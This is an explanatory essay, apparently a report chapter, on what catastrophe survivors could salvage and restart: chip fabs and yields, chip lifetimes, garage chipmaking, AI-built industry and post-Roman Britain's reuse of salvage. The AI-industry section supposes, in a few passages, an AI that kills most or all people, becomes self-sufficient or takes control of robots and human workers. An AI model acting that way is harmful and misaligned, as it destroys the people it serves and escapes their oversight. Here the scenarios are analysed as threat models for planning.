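Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps over about three months, while older designs need a few hundred steps. Fans push air through filters day and night to keep out dust. Other equipment strips salts, bacteria and dissolved gases from tap water to make the ultrapure water that rinses the wafers. A large fab can use 10 million litres of water a day, as much as 100,000 people using 100 litres each. It also needs regular deliveries of very pure gases, including silane, which can catch fire on contact with air, and arsine, which is highly poisonous.

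McGuire (2025) writes in *Protecting the Foundation*, a statement to the US Congress, that the machines account for 70 to 80% of the cost of an advanced fab and that five companies hold 80 to 85% of the market for them. The most complex is a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. It has more than 100,000 parts and produces its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second.

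Fabs rely on the makers of these machines to keep them running. Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, earned nearly 30% of its 2019 revenue from services, according to 3D InCites. Some fabs pay to have the makers' engineers on site, while others do the daily maintenance themselves and call the makers in for serious problems.

### How small errors add up

A chip works only if nearly every step in making it goes right. The success rates multiply, as they do for the machines on an automated line, so if each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the share of good chips (the yield) is *p*^*n*.

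| Success rate of each step | 50 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 99% | 61% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 8% | Almost none | Almost none |

If a chip takes 1,000 steps to make, a crew that gets each step right 99% of the time would make about one good chip in 23,000. With a 50-step process, about 60% of the same crew's chips would be good, so survivors should look at much older designs, which take fewer steps.

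Smaller chips are also more likely to work. If dust and other faults cause an average of *D* randomly scattered fatal defects per square centimetre, about e^(−*AD*) of chips with an area of *A* square centimetres will work. With three defects per square centimetre, 5% of 1-square-centimetre chips would work, compared with 86% of chips a twentieth of that size.

Low yield also makes faults hard to find. A bad step may not show up until somebody tests the finished chip, and by then the wafer has been through hundreds of other steps. Engineers find faults sooner by testing partly finished wafers, but a team that could test only finished chips would get about four attempts a year.

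### Samsung's four weeks in Austin

In February 2021, a winter storm cut power across Texas and shut the fabs around Austin. King's *Texas power failures shut down chip factories* (2021) reported that Samsung had stopped production and that NXP, a large supplier of car chips, had idled two plants. Samsung's site had roughly 3,000 employees and thousands of contractors, according to a news report quoted by Baas, and its suppliers were still in business.

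A Samsung executive said the company had time to prepare and recovered sooner than it expected, but the shutdown still lasted four weeks, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. Data Center Dynamics reported that the fab took over a month to return to full capacity. The outage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won ($270–360 million), or roughly $3,800 to $5,100 per wafer.

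NXP has described its restart in more detail. Even a power cut of a fraction of a second makes its fabs pause for a full recheck. Staff normally take about a week to idle a fab safely and two more to restart it. This time the fabs lost electricity on 15 February, then most of their gas and water. When the utilities came back in late February, crews spent days on the safety systems, heating and cooling before other workers could enter the cleanrooms. Staff then had to power up just under 1,000 machines in each fab and check every one for particles a thousandth as wide as a hair. The work was still going on in mid-March.

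Cold had done some of the worst damage, bursting copper pipes in the air-handling units. Nobody had expected to replace these units during the life of the building. Workers cut a hole in the roof and used a crane to swap them, at about 450 kilograms each. An unheated fab could need major repairs after its first hard frost.

Survivors would not care about the ruined wafers, and they could accept chips that a carmaker would reject. A pandemic might also give staff enough time to shut a fab down properly. But about 20 people stayed at each of NXP's fabs around the clock to watch the machinery, while backup generators kept the stored chemicals and gases stable. Nobody would be watching the machinery or keeping the generators running at an abandoned fab, so salvagers should stay away from its gas cabinets and chemical stores unless someone in their group is trained to handle these materials.

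### Fujian Jinhua after the engineers left

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company founded in 2016 to make memory chips in Jinjiang, lost outside engineers and suppliers but kept its machines. By autumn 2018 it had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 wafers a month, with plans for 60,000. The United States then accused it of stealing trade secrets and restricted exports to it from 30 October, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018).

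Engineers from Applied Materials left Jinhua the same day, according to Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Two other American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, also recalled their staff. ASML's staff left within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees learned of this only afterwards.

Jinhua initially meant to continue production, and trucks were still delivering chemicals in November. But it had also depended on the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which had sent about 300 engineers. More than 200 of them had gone home by January 2019, and Jinhua was due to halt production by March because its imported materials were running out, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

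The recovery began in late 2022, about four years after the ban, when engineers from the Chinese technology company Huawei reportedly arrived to help restart production, according to Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. Manners's *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (2022) reports that construction at the closed fab had resumed by December. A US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. By January 2025 it was making small batches of low-grade memory with Huawei's support, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Memory Makers, Led by CXMT, Advance in the DRAM Market* (2025). Shilov's *Leading DRAM makers may stop producing DDR4 and DDR3 by late 2025* lists Jinhua among the companies increasing output of DDR4, an older type of memory.

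Huawei has hired hundreds of engineers with experience at leading chipmakers and toolmakers and sent them to help its partners across China, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*. Survivors could not recruit this way if most such engineers were dead.

Jinhua lost its toolmakers' engineers, its development partner and its imported materials within a few months, so nobody can tell how long it would have run if it had lost only the engineers. The blacklisting and the criminal case also contributed to the four-year gap, along with technical difficulty. But survivors would lose all three too, and the shortage of materials would probably stop them first.

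SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, provides better evidence on servicing alone. American toolmakers began withdrawing their staff from China after new US rules in October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines, according to Fortune (2024). SMIC had trouble with yields after its annual maintenance in early 2025. In *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*, Tom's Hardware infers that SMIC's own engineers lacked the toolmakers' formal qualifications. SMIC still shipped 15% more that quarter than the quarter before. A skilled workforce can therefore replace some of the toolmakers' engineers, at least while others keep coming. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its ASML machines running without ASML's servicing, though he was arguing for a ban on that servicing.

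Making replacement machines would be harder still. McGuire says a fab that used only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than those that went on sale in 2004. Survivors would have far fewer engineers than China has.

### If every chip worker vanished

In his joint interview with Cotra, Lee imagines a more extreme case in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a certain machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

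Some chip workers would probably survive a pandemic, but they would lack the billions of other people, the power grid and the chemical industry that still exist in Lee's example. Suppose a fab depends on 1,000 pieces of tacit knowledge, each held by 20 people. If 10% of people survive, about 120 pieces will be lost. If 1% survive, about 820 will be. One or two experienced engineers would greatly help survivors restart a power plant, but a fab with one or two would still be missing hundreds of pieces of knowledge.

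Nobody has tested Lee's guess of decades, but it does not seem far-fetched for the most advanced chips, since a team making four full attempts a year would get only 40 in ten years. Older chips would probably take much less time. Samsung produced its first modern memory chip in 1983, less than a year after deciding to enter the business, but it had a design licensed from the American company Micron and engineers who had worked in the United States.

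In her answers to Lee, Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this kind of factory knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. This would help human survivors only if they could find such a system, power it and trust its advice. The training would probably involve trade secrets, so the AI might run only in a few companies' data centres.

She also argues that an AI could become so good at learning in general that it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is the more useful of her two answers for human survivors, who can learn the same way, though much more slowly. Many copies of an AI could study different faults at once and share what they found, while a small group of people would have to divide its time between chips and food. An AI would still have to wait for wafers to go through the machines.

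### How long existing chips would last

Survivors might not need new chips for decades. People use roughly 7 billion smartphones today, so if 1% of people survived, there would be almost 90 phones for each of them, as well as computers, cars and warehouses full of spare parts.

In the online discussion about an AI's survival, Gwern made a similar point about an AI that had killed everyone. He thinks that half of all chips would still work after several decades, or longer if nobody used them, and that billions of processors would be usable in a century, perhaps after mild repair. These claims are consistent, since with a half-life of 30 years, 10% of chips would still work after 100 years, or 2 billion out of every 20 billion.

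There is fairly good evidence that the chips themselves can last for decades. Many home computers from the early 1980s still run. The computers on Voyager 1, a space probe launched in 1977, were still working in 2024, although one failed memory chip had garbled the probe's data for five months. Manufacturers often give boxed chips a shelf life of only a few years, mainly because the metal contacts become harder to solder. Damp is the main danger in storage, since it can corrode the contacts and the fine wires inside.

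Heavy use shortens a chip's life. AI Impacts puts the life of a graphics processor at five to seven years, and data from a large training run suggests a similar figure. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a processor, about 9% would fail each year, and half would be gone after about seven years. Some of the faulty processors probably worked again after a restart, so 9% may be too high. A processor kept in a box, or run for an hour a day, should last much longer.

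A century is still a guess. The first commercial silicon integrated circuits appeared only about 65 years ago, and their components were thousands of times larger than those in today's processors.

Gwern's "mild repair" is more doubtful, because a chip is useless unless the parts around it work. The table gives typical figures from manufacturers and industry standards for cool, dry storage.

| Part | Typical life in storage | What goes wrong |
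|---|---|---|
| Processor | Decades | Damp corrodes the contacts |
| Ceramic capacitor | Decades | Cracks if the board bends |
| Electrolytic capacitor | 10–20 years | The liquid inside dries up or leaks |
| Flash chip with a device's startup program | 20 years or more | Stored charge leaks away |
| Solid-state drive | 1 year if worn out, about 10 if nearly new | Stored charge leaks away |
| Hard disk | 5–20 years | Moving parts stick |
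| Magnetic tape | 15–30 years | The tape decays, or no drive can read it |

Electrolytic capacitors smooth the current in most power supplies and inverters. Engineers usually assume that their life doubles for every 10°C of cooling:

*L* = *L*₀ · 2^((*T*₀ − *T*)/10)

Here *L*₀ is the rated life at temperature *T*₀, and *T* is the actual temperature. A capacitor rated for 2,000 hours at 105°C should last 128,000 hours, or almost 15 years, at 45°C. The formula gives 83 years at 20°C, but the rubber seal usually fails long before that. A survivor with a soldering iron can replace old capacitors, though spares age too. New capacitors are much easier to make than chips, because a crude electrolytic one needs only aluminium foil, paper and a salt solution such as borax in water.

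Flash memory is a less obvious problem. It stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks out, especially if the memory is hot or worn. The industry standard requires a consumer solid-state drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for only a year without power at 30°C. Most devices also keep their startup program in a small flash chip. If that program fades, the device will not start, even if its hardware still works. Survivors could restore the program with an inexpensive chip programmer if somebody had saved a copy in time and no software lock prevented it.

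Hard disks keep data for years without power, but they can fail mechanically. The backup company Backblaze, which runs hundreds of thousands of them, loses about 1.5% a year. If each stored disk had a 5% chance of failing in a year, and people checked three copies annually and replaced any that had failed, all three would fail in the same year about once in 8,000 years. Copying a 100-gigabyte library to a new disk takes about 17 minutes at 100 megabytes a second. Even a group of 1,000 people could do this work, and it should also print the most important pages.

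Survivors could have plenty of chips and still lack the one they need, because a phone processor cannot replace the controller in a solar inverter. They would do best to collect several identical inverters, radios and pumps and keep some for parts. They should also remove batteries before storing equipment, because a leaking battery can destroy a circuit board.

### Chips from a garage

The American hobbyist Sam Zeloof has made chips in his parents' garage. In 2018, while still at school, he made an amplifier with six transistors, the tiny switches that make up chips. By 2021 he was making chips with 100 transistors each. At least one worked completely, and in at least two others about 80% of the transistors worked.

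The basic method has far fewer steps than a modern fab's:

1. Heat a wafer to about 1,000°C in a furnace so that a layer of glass-like oxide grows on it.
2. Coat it with a light-sensitive film and shine the pattern onto it. Zeloof used a modified projector and a microscope.
3. Dissolve the exposed oxide with acid.
4. Heat the wafer again with phosphorus or boron, which enters the bare silicon and changes how it conducts.
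5. Add aluminium for the wiring, and remove what isn't needed.

Hydrofluoric acid is usually used to etch the oxide, and even a fairly small burn from it can kill. For his 100-transistor chips, Zeloof bought surplus wafers to which a factory had already added two of the most difficult layers, so he could avoid dangerous gases such as silane. Survivors would have to salvage wafers too, since purifying silicon takes an industry of its own. A single box of 25 wafers, each 200 mm across, has room for more than 25,000 chips measuring 5 mm by 5 mm.

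The Intel 4004, a 1971 processor designed for a desk calculator, has about 2,300 transistors, roughly the same size as Zeloof's. If each transistor has a 99.9% chance of working, 10% of the chips will work. At 99%, only about one in 10 billion will. Survivors would need much better results than Zeloof's to make even a very simple computer.

Simpler parts would be more useful. The 555, a timer chip from the early 1970s that is still popular, has only about 25 transistors. Inverters and motor drives need large individual transistors that can switch heavy currents, and factories were already making basic types in the 1960s. A group able to make these parts could build crude replacements for its failing inverters.

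A group of 1,000 should store salvaged electronics well rather than try to make chips. The US chip industry employs about 345,000 people, including designers, so a random group of 1,000 Americans would include about one of them. A town of 100,000 would have about 100 and might start a small workshop after some decades, perhaps in a university cleanroom, where students already make simple transistors with hand-operated equipment. A group of 10 million would have about 10,000, more than three times as many as Samsung employed in Austin, but they would come from many companies and know different machines. This group might eventually restart an old fab that makes chips in a few hundred steps, if it could pool enough gases, wafers and spare parts from other fabs. It would have to start while its experienced engineers were still alive to train others, even though it might not need new chips until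 after they had died.

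## Industry built and run by AI

A chip fab is hard to restart, but people designed its machines and ran them until the catastrophe. A powerful AI might build its own industry and then stop working, leaving machines that no living person had ever operated. No such industry exists in 2026. Today's AI tools offer some evidence of how usable it might be, but anything beyond that is projection.

### What a self-sufficient AI would need

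Ajeya Cotra, of the AI research organisation METR, describes self-sufficient AI more fully in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It has to be able to go on copying itself indefinitely without people. If it ran on hardware like today's, it would need:

- chips, and buildings to house them
- power stations, and the ability to repair them and build more
- mines, for example for the very pure quartz that silicon wafers are made from
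- factories that turn the quartz into wafers and the wafers into chips
- robots that can operate and repair all of this, including one another

More efficient software would let the AI run more copies of itself on the same chips for a while, but the AI would eventually need more hardware. To last for centuries, it would also have to cope with scarce materials, geomagnetic storms and pollution from its own factories.

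An AI could be capable of all this and still not be self-sufficient. If companies had relied on human crews to run their power stations, for instance, the AI might not be able to build enough robots to replace them before the grid failed.

### What AI runs in late 2026

AI is far from self-sufficient today. Another post in Planned Obsolescence points out that if nobody could do farm work, combine harvesters would sit idle and farm output would fall to zero. The same is true of every other major sector. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but nobody seems to have counted them.

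Staff at two gas power plants can ask an AI assistant in ordinary English what could have caused an alarm or shutdown. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes the system. Fu and Gabriel work for its maker, the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova. A fixed program traces the signals through the plant's control logic, and a language model explains the result. The assistant runs on a single server in the plant, without internet access, and cannot operate any equipment.

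*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 industrial systems of this kind. Three-quarters were prototypes or in early trials, and only eight were in use or close to it. The systems were most often meant to assist people, while controlling equipment made up a tenth of the purposes listed. The review covers work published up to September 2025, so more systems are probably in use now.

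Researchers are giving AI more direct control of industrial equipment. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that read live signals from a factory's controllers and issue commands. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an agent that writes the controllers' programs. But Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that process plants still rely heavily on their operators when something goes wrong. They suggest letting an AI propose each step of a recovery and having separate software check it before the plant carries it out.

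AI also depends on people to repair its data centres. When a company trains a model, hundreds of thousands of processors speed up and slow down together, and a site designed for 1 gigawatt may draw 1.5 for a split second. Malik (2026) reports in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that these swings wear out equipment. Turbines have cracked, cranks have broken off gas engines, and some batteries have needed replacing within months or weeks. One person who finances data centres said some were running only about 80% of the time.

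An AI that lost its repair crews might lose its power supply long before its processors wore out, although it could reduce the strain on that supply by not training new models. Survivors who want to salvage a turbine from the AI's site should inspect it for cracks before starting it.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not by early 2036. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements.

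They disagree mainly about robots. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Cotra says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but that these are not very useful, mostly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. Better AI could make the same robots useful. She expects AI to speed up AI research first, then learn physical work from much less data than it needs now. It might also do without robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do.

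Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is difficult for robots. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be worth buying. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a good prototype to make 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots.

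He bases this partly on experience. About six years before the interview, he wrote that small delivery robots made by the company Starship seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

The number of robots depends heavily on how fast production grows. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 10 billion after twenty. If output doubled every two years instead, the totals would be about 750,000 and 25 million. Repairs could slow growth further. A fleet of 10 million robots that each needed a new motor every week would use 520 million motors a year.

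Lee's examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly when people do the engineering and profits are small, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI does the engineering, as Cotra expects. Still, both forecasts imply that if a catastrophe happened in the next few years, the industry left behind would more likely than not have been run by people.

### Why the date matters to survivors

An AI that kills most people while it still depends on them will probably break down and leave ordinary power stations and factories behind. A self-sufficient AI would not break down for lack of people, so survivors could inherit its industry only if something else disabled the AI, such as a software fault shared by every copy, a war with another AI or a geomagnetic storm.

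It could also stop because it had made a mistake. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. An AI that misjudged this could kill most people and then fail because it still needed something only they could do.

The table shows what survivors might find in each case. Only its first row describes industry that exists today.

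| When the AI stops | Who built the industry | Who last ran it | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| While it needs tens of millions of people | People | People | The same as for any power station or factory |
| While it needs a few thousand people | People and AI | AI, with some human help | Run the older machines, and adapt some newer ones |
| Years after it became self-sufficient | Mostly AI | AI | Strip it for motors, cables and metal |

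AI-built machines could soon outnumber human-built ones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) projects from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. If the stock of machines grew equally fast, only about 3% of it would be human-built after five years. But the human-built machines would still exist unless the AI had scrapped them, and they would be more than enough for a small surviving population.

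The longer an AI had been developing its own technology, the less of it survivors would recognise. Cotra thinks AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Survivors could not salvage parts from such machines.

### People working on an AI's instructions

Before robots can do everything, an AI might direct human workers. Cotra and Lee imagine workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what the AI tells them. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people cheaply, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. *The industrial explosion* also puts this stage first, because it needs smarter AI but no new machinery, and projects that this stage could multiply physical output by ten within a few years.

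Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need at this stage. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

The number of people doing such work affects how much practical skill survives. If 30 million of the world's 8 billion people did it, a random group of 1,000 survivors would include about four of them, and a group of 100,000 about 375. If only 5,000 did, even a group of 10 million would include about six. The actual number of surviving workers might be higher, since an AI that still needed them would have a reason to keep them alive.

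Workers who had taken instructions from an AI through an earpiece would be good with tools and know where things were. Someone who had replaced 200 pump seals could probably replace another without help. But they might not know why the seal had failed, or whether it needed replacing, because the AI had always worked that out. Drivers who follow satellite navigation tend to learn a route less well than those who use a map, and these workers may likewise have learned less about the equipment they repaired.

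If somebody had saved the AI's instructions, they could be more useful than the workers' memories. At 1 gigabyte an hour, 100,000 hours of recorded repairs would fit on five 20-terabyte disks. The recordings would show faults in real machines, which manuals rarely do. Survivors would need to find them before the disks failed, and the only copies might be in a distant data centre.

### Missing controls and unfamiliar code

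A machine that only robots use does not need gauges, handwheels, warning labels or stairs. After a cyberattack in 2019, Norsk Hydro regretted removing some of its manual controls, and an AI would have even less reason to install any. It might also fill a building with nitrogen to prevent rust and fire, and the nitrogen would suffocate anyone who walked in.

Robots do not always make machines harder for people to use. Humanoid robots can work with handles and tools made for people, so an AI with plenty of them might keep existing machine designs. Lee suggests that cheap robots with clumsy hands might need machines with bigger knobs, which people could turn too.

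Control programs are a more serious obstacle, because they are hard to follow even when engineers write them for one another. The printed logic of one gas turbine controller that Fu and Gabriel worked with runs to 6,979 pages. Reading it at a page a minute would take 116 hours, and the work would have to be repeated at the next plant, because no two plants have the same configuration.

The logic consists of small blocks connected by signals. One block in that controller helps decide whether to shut down the turbine when a valve is in the wrong position. Its rule is

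(A + D) · ~B · C

where + means "or", · means "and", and ~ means "not". The block's output turns on if A or D is true, B is false and C is true. This is easy enough to understand, but the controller has 28,189 blocks, and tracing the cause of one shutdown through them can take a senior engineer hours.

An AI could write longer programs, without names or comments to help a person. The programs would still have to work within the controllers' limits, and if the controllers were ordinary ones, survivors could read the programs with ordinary engineering software. They could also bypass much of the code. A pump that needs thousands of lines of logic to work safely with the rest of a refinery can fill a water tank with only a switch and an overload cut-out.

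Fu and Gabriel first tried to build their assistant by having an AI model read the printed diagrams, but only about half of the connections it reported were correct. The plant's control engineers then told them that the original software could export everything in a usable form. Survivors should look for the original files, and for anyone who knows where they are, before they try to decipher a printout.

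### Radio chips that look random

AI has already designed hardware that experts find hard to understand. At Princeton, Kaushik Sengupta's group uses AI to design parts of radio chips. Engineers normally start with familiar components and adjust them until the circuit does what they need. According to Princeton University (2025), the group instead starts with what the chip has to do and works backwards, which produces unintuitive designs that outperform conventional ones. In *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta told The Engineer, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

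The strange part of such a chip is a flat metal pattern that shapes the radio signal. The pattern is a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty, which a program changes until the pattern meets the specification. An 18 by 18 grid has 2^324 possible patterns, or about 3 × 10^97, so the program can find ones that no engineer would think of. If a pattern doesn't work, engineers have no established way to find out why.

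AI may be able to help with that too. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave a language model 22 patterns as plain text and asked it to explain them as ordinary circuits. It identified the signal paths correctly in all 22, but its frequencies for the features of the AI-designed patterns were about 16% too low. They then gave it seven designs that had failed their specification. Using up to five simulations per design and changing no more than twelve tiles, the model improved all seven and fixed five. In one case it changed only two tiles.

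Zhou and Sengupta did not test whether random changes would have done as well with the same number of simulations, so it is unclear how much the model's understanding helped. But the experiment suggests that "cannot really understand" is too strong. *Alpha-RF* (2026) also suggests this. It presents an AI tool that designs radio filters at least as good as those of experienced engineers, in seconds instead of hours, and reports signs that the tool had learned intuitions like theirs.

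A strange pattern inside a chip matters little to survivors, because they could not repair an ordinary chip either and can use a radio without understanding it. Strange designs would be a bigger problem in machines that people need to open and repair, such as pumps and gearboxes, but the Princeton work does not show that AI would design those the same way.

### Neural networks as controllers

An AI might control its machines with neural networks instead of written rules. A neural network calculates its output using a large set of numbers set during training. Even a small network, with 20 sensor readings, two layers of 64 artificial neurons and five outputs, has 5,829 of these numbers. Survivors could print them on a few sheets of paper, but they would not find a readable rule such as "close the valve above 90°C" among them.

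Fully explaining a much larger network is still a research problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team explained a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now make sense of most neurons even in very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

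A network that runs a pump would be far smaller than the models these researchers study, and survivors could learn a lot about it without looking inside. They could disconnect it from the machine, feed it different sets of sensor readings and record its output. But it may behave badly in conditions that were not in its training, such as a worn bearing or a weak power supply. For a simple machine, replacing the network with a switch, a thermostat or a person at a valve would be safer.

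### What would still be familiar

A motor designed by an AI obeys the same physics as any other. An ordinary alternating-current motor with four magnetic poles turns at slightly less than 120 × 50 / 4 = 1,500 revolutions a minute on a 50 Hz supply. Robots often use permanent-magnet motors, which need an electronic drive to run but can generate electricity without the drive if a water wheel turns the shaft. An electrician can test either kind with an ordinary meter.

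An AI would probably also use many standard parts, at least at first, because it would start with human factories and their stocks of bolts, bearings and cables. Its machines might report their own faults, as tractors do now. That would help only if the reports were in a form people could read, rather than a code meant for an AI that had stopped running.

Plain-language assistants could fill that gap. The one at the gas plants already works without the internet, so survivors could use something similar if they could power its server. In a 40-question test, it scored 94% for correctness, although another AI did the marking. It can also make mistakes that a beginner would miss. When it explained the valve rule, it called one signal a high-temperature condition, but the signal's name contains the number 14, the industry's standard code for an underspeed device.

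General-purpose robots would be the most valuable find if they still worked. One that used 500 watts for eight hours would need 4 kWh a day, a small part of the 163 kWh budget for 1,000 people. But its software might depend on a data centre, and its parts might not last. Suppose each robot has a motor that wears out after 168 hours of work, as in Lee's example of a weekly breakdown. If the motors were half worn on average, 1,000 abandoned robots would supply enough to keep ten robots working eight hours a day for about three years.

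Survivors would also have to decide whether a robot was safe to turn on. Its software might be a copy of the AI that had killed most people, or might obey that AI if the robot connected to a network. They should start with software that can only give advice, running on a computer with no connection to anything else. A large group might eventually erase a robot's software and write a simpler replacement.

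The United States has about 190,000 electrical engineers, so a random group of 1,000 Americans would have a little more than a 50% chance of including none. Such a group should avoid AI-built plants, except to take motors, cables and solar panels from places clearly safe to enter. A town of 100,000 would have about 57 electrical engineers and could fit manual controls to pumps and small turbines. A group of 10 million would have about 5,700, enough to study whole plants and restart some of the simpler ones. It could also copy what it could measure, such as the shape of a more efficient turbine blade, even if nobody knew how the AI had designed it.

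## Britain after Rome, a society living on salvage

Britain after about 400 is the closest historical case of people living among things they could use but no longer make. Rome, busy with wars elsewhere, withdrew its soldiers and officials and stopped sending coins. Within about a generation, the towns, the money economy and the state had collapsed. Robin Fleming, a historian at Boston College, has studied what people did with the metal, stone and pottery left behind.

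Historians know of no sudden mass death in Britain around 400, and Roman technology was far simpler than a power station. So the case is most useful for judging what happens to skills when trade and specialists disappear.

### What people took from the ruins

In the second and third centuries, Britain smelted more than 2,200 tons of iron a year, according to *Scavenging Iron from the Ruins of Roman Britain* (2025), a summary of Fleming's work. If Britain had 3 million people, that was about 0.7 kilograms per person, enough to make nails cheap. Archaeologists found almost a million nails at one short-lived fort in Scotland. The Romans relied on specialized charcoal burners, smelters and smiths, and on merchants who moved the metal between them, rather than on any secret method.

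This system began to fail in the late 300s. Smiths at Southwark and Ickham in Kent were collecting scrap metal, some of it centuries old, and work at both places had stopped by 420. Nailed coffins and hobnailed boots largely disappeared. Before the temple at Bath collapsed in about 450, somebody hacked out the lead clamps that held its stones together.

Elsewhere people pulled out iron clamps and two-pound nails, stripped lead water pipes and took pots from graves, according to Harvard Gazette's *Medieval recycling* (2010). They reforged most of the scrap but kept tools, spoons and harnesses that still worked. Some reuse was ritual and had nothing to do with shortage. Fleming (2016), in *The ritual recycling of Roman building material*, describes more than forty wells where people deposited old building material. But Fleming (2012), in *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome's Metal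 Economy*, concludes that most people were profoundly poor for three or four generations.

The table gives approximate dates, from Fleming's work where possible and otherwise from general histories of the period.

| Material | How long people reused Roman supplies | When new production returned |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | Into the 600s | Growing in the 600s, commercial by the mid-700s |
| Brass and bronze | Into the 800s | New metal arriving from about 650 |
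| Pottery | Mostly the 400s and 500s | Slow wheels and kilns from about 700, fast wheels from the late 800s |
| Building stone | Nearly all church stone until the 1000s | Quarrying common from the 1000s |
| Brick and tile | Until the 1300s | Brick from about 1200 |

### How archaeologists recognise reused metal

The composition of a copper alloy can show that it was recycled. Bronze is copper with tin, and brass is copper with zinc, so melting brass with leaded bronze produces metal that contains tin, zinc and lead. Pollard, Bray and colleagues looked for this mixture in a database of about 5,340 analyses of British metal. About three-quarters of the objects from 430 to 650 contained more than 1% of each of the three metals. In the next period the share fell to about a quarter, as fresh metal arrived, probably from the Continent.

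But the share of mixed metal had been rising since the first century. Recycling was already common when Roman Britain was prosperous, so it does not prove a collapse by itself.

Iron is harder to read. Bentley and colleagues (2023), in *'The sword that was broken …'*, write that there are "no clear criteria" for identifying recycled iron, partly because smiths routinely forge several pieces into one object and partly because old iron survives badly. Archaeologists look for slag instead, because smelting leaves a lot of it. A smith who reuses a clamp only has to soften it in a fire. A smelter has to remove the oxygen from ore, using carbon monoxide from burning charcoal:

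Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

Smelting melts the waste rock in ore, which runs off as slag. Roman smelters left enormous heaps of slag, but the few known smelting sites from the 400s and 500s typically have only a few kilograms. The Harvard Gazette reports that most villages still had a smithy but could no longer make metal from ore.

### How potters lost the wheel

Potters in Britain lost Roman skills gradually. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming describe "slightly odd" pots from about 400 onwards, made by local potters trying to replace goods that no longer arrived from large workshops. The potters knew the Roman shapes, and many still had wheels and kilns, but they got details wrong. At Bestwall Quarry in Dorset, some of the last potters prepared clay, fired pots and lined kilns badly. By the mid-400s fewer Roman techniques remained, and eventually the wheel and the kiln disappeared too.

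People went on making pots by hand, so Fleming's claim, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, that Britain was then "a-ceramic" for 600 years is too strong. Some people also looked after old pots. *In Small Things Forgotten Redux* (Fleming, 2013) describes a worn Roman pot that a family seems to have saved for a funeral.

Potters had Roman pots all around them to copy, but they may have lacked customers. Suppose a full-time potter makes 5,000 pots a year and a household breaks five. The potter then needs 1,000 households to supply. If roads and markets fail and the potter can sell only to a village of 40 households, demand falls to 200 pots a year, or about two weeks' work. That is too little to live on and hardly justifies building a wheel and kiln. At four people per household, a group of 1,000 survivors would employ a potter for about three months a year, while a town of 100,000 would employ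 25 potters full-time.

Boston College's *School Notes* (2021), describing Fleming's book on the period, lists plank-making, quarrying, tanning and commercial butchery among the other skills that largely disappeared, and says the reasons for the breakdown "remain unclear".

### Places where metalworking continued

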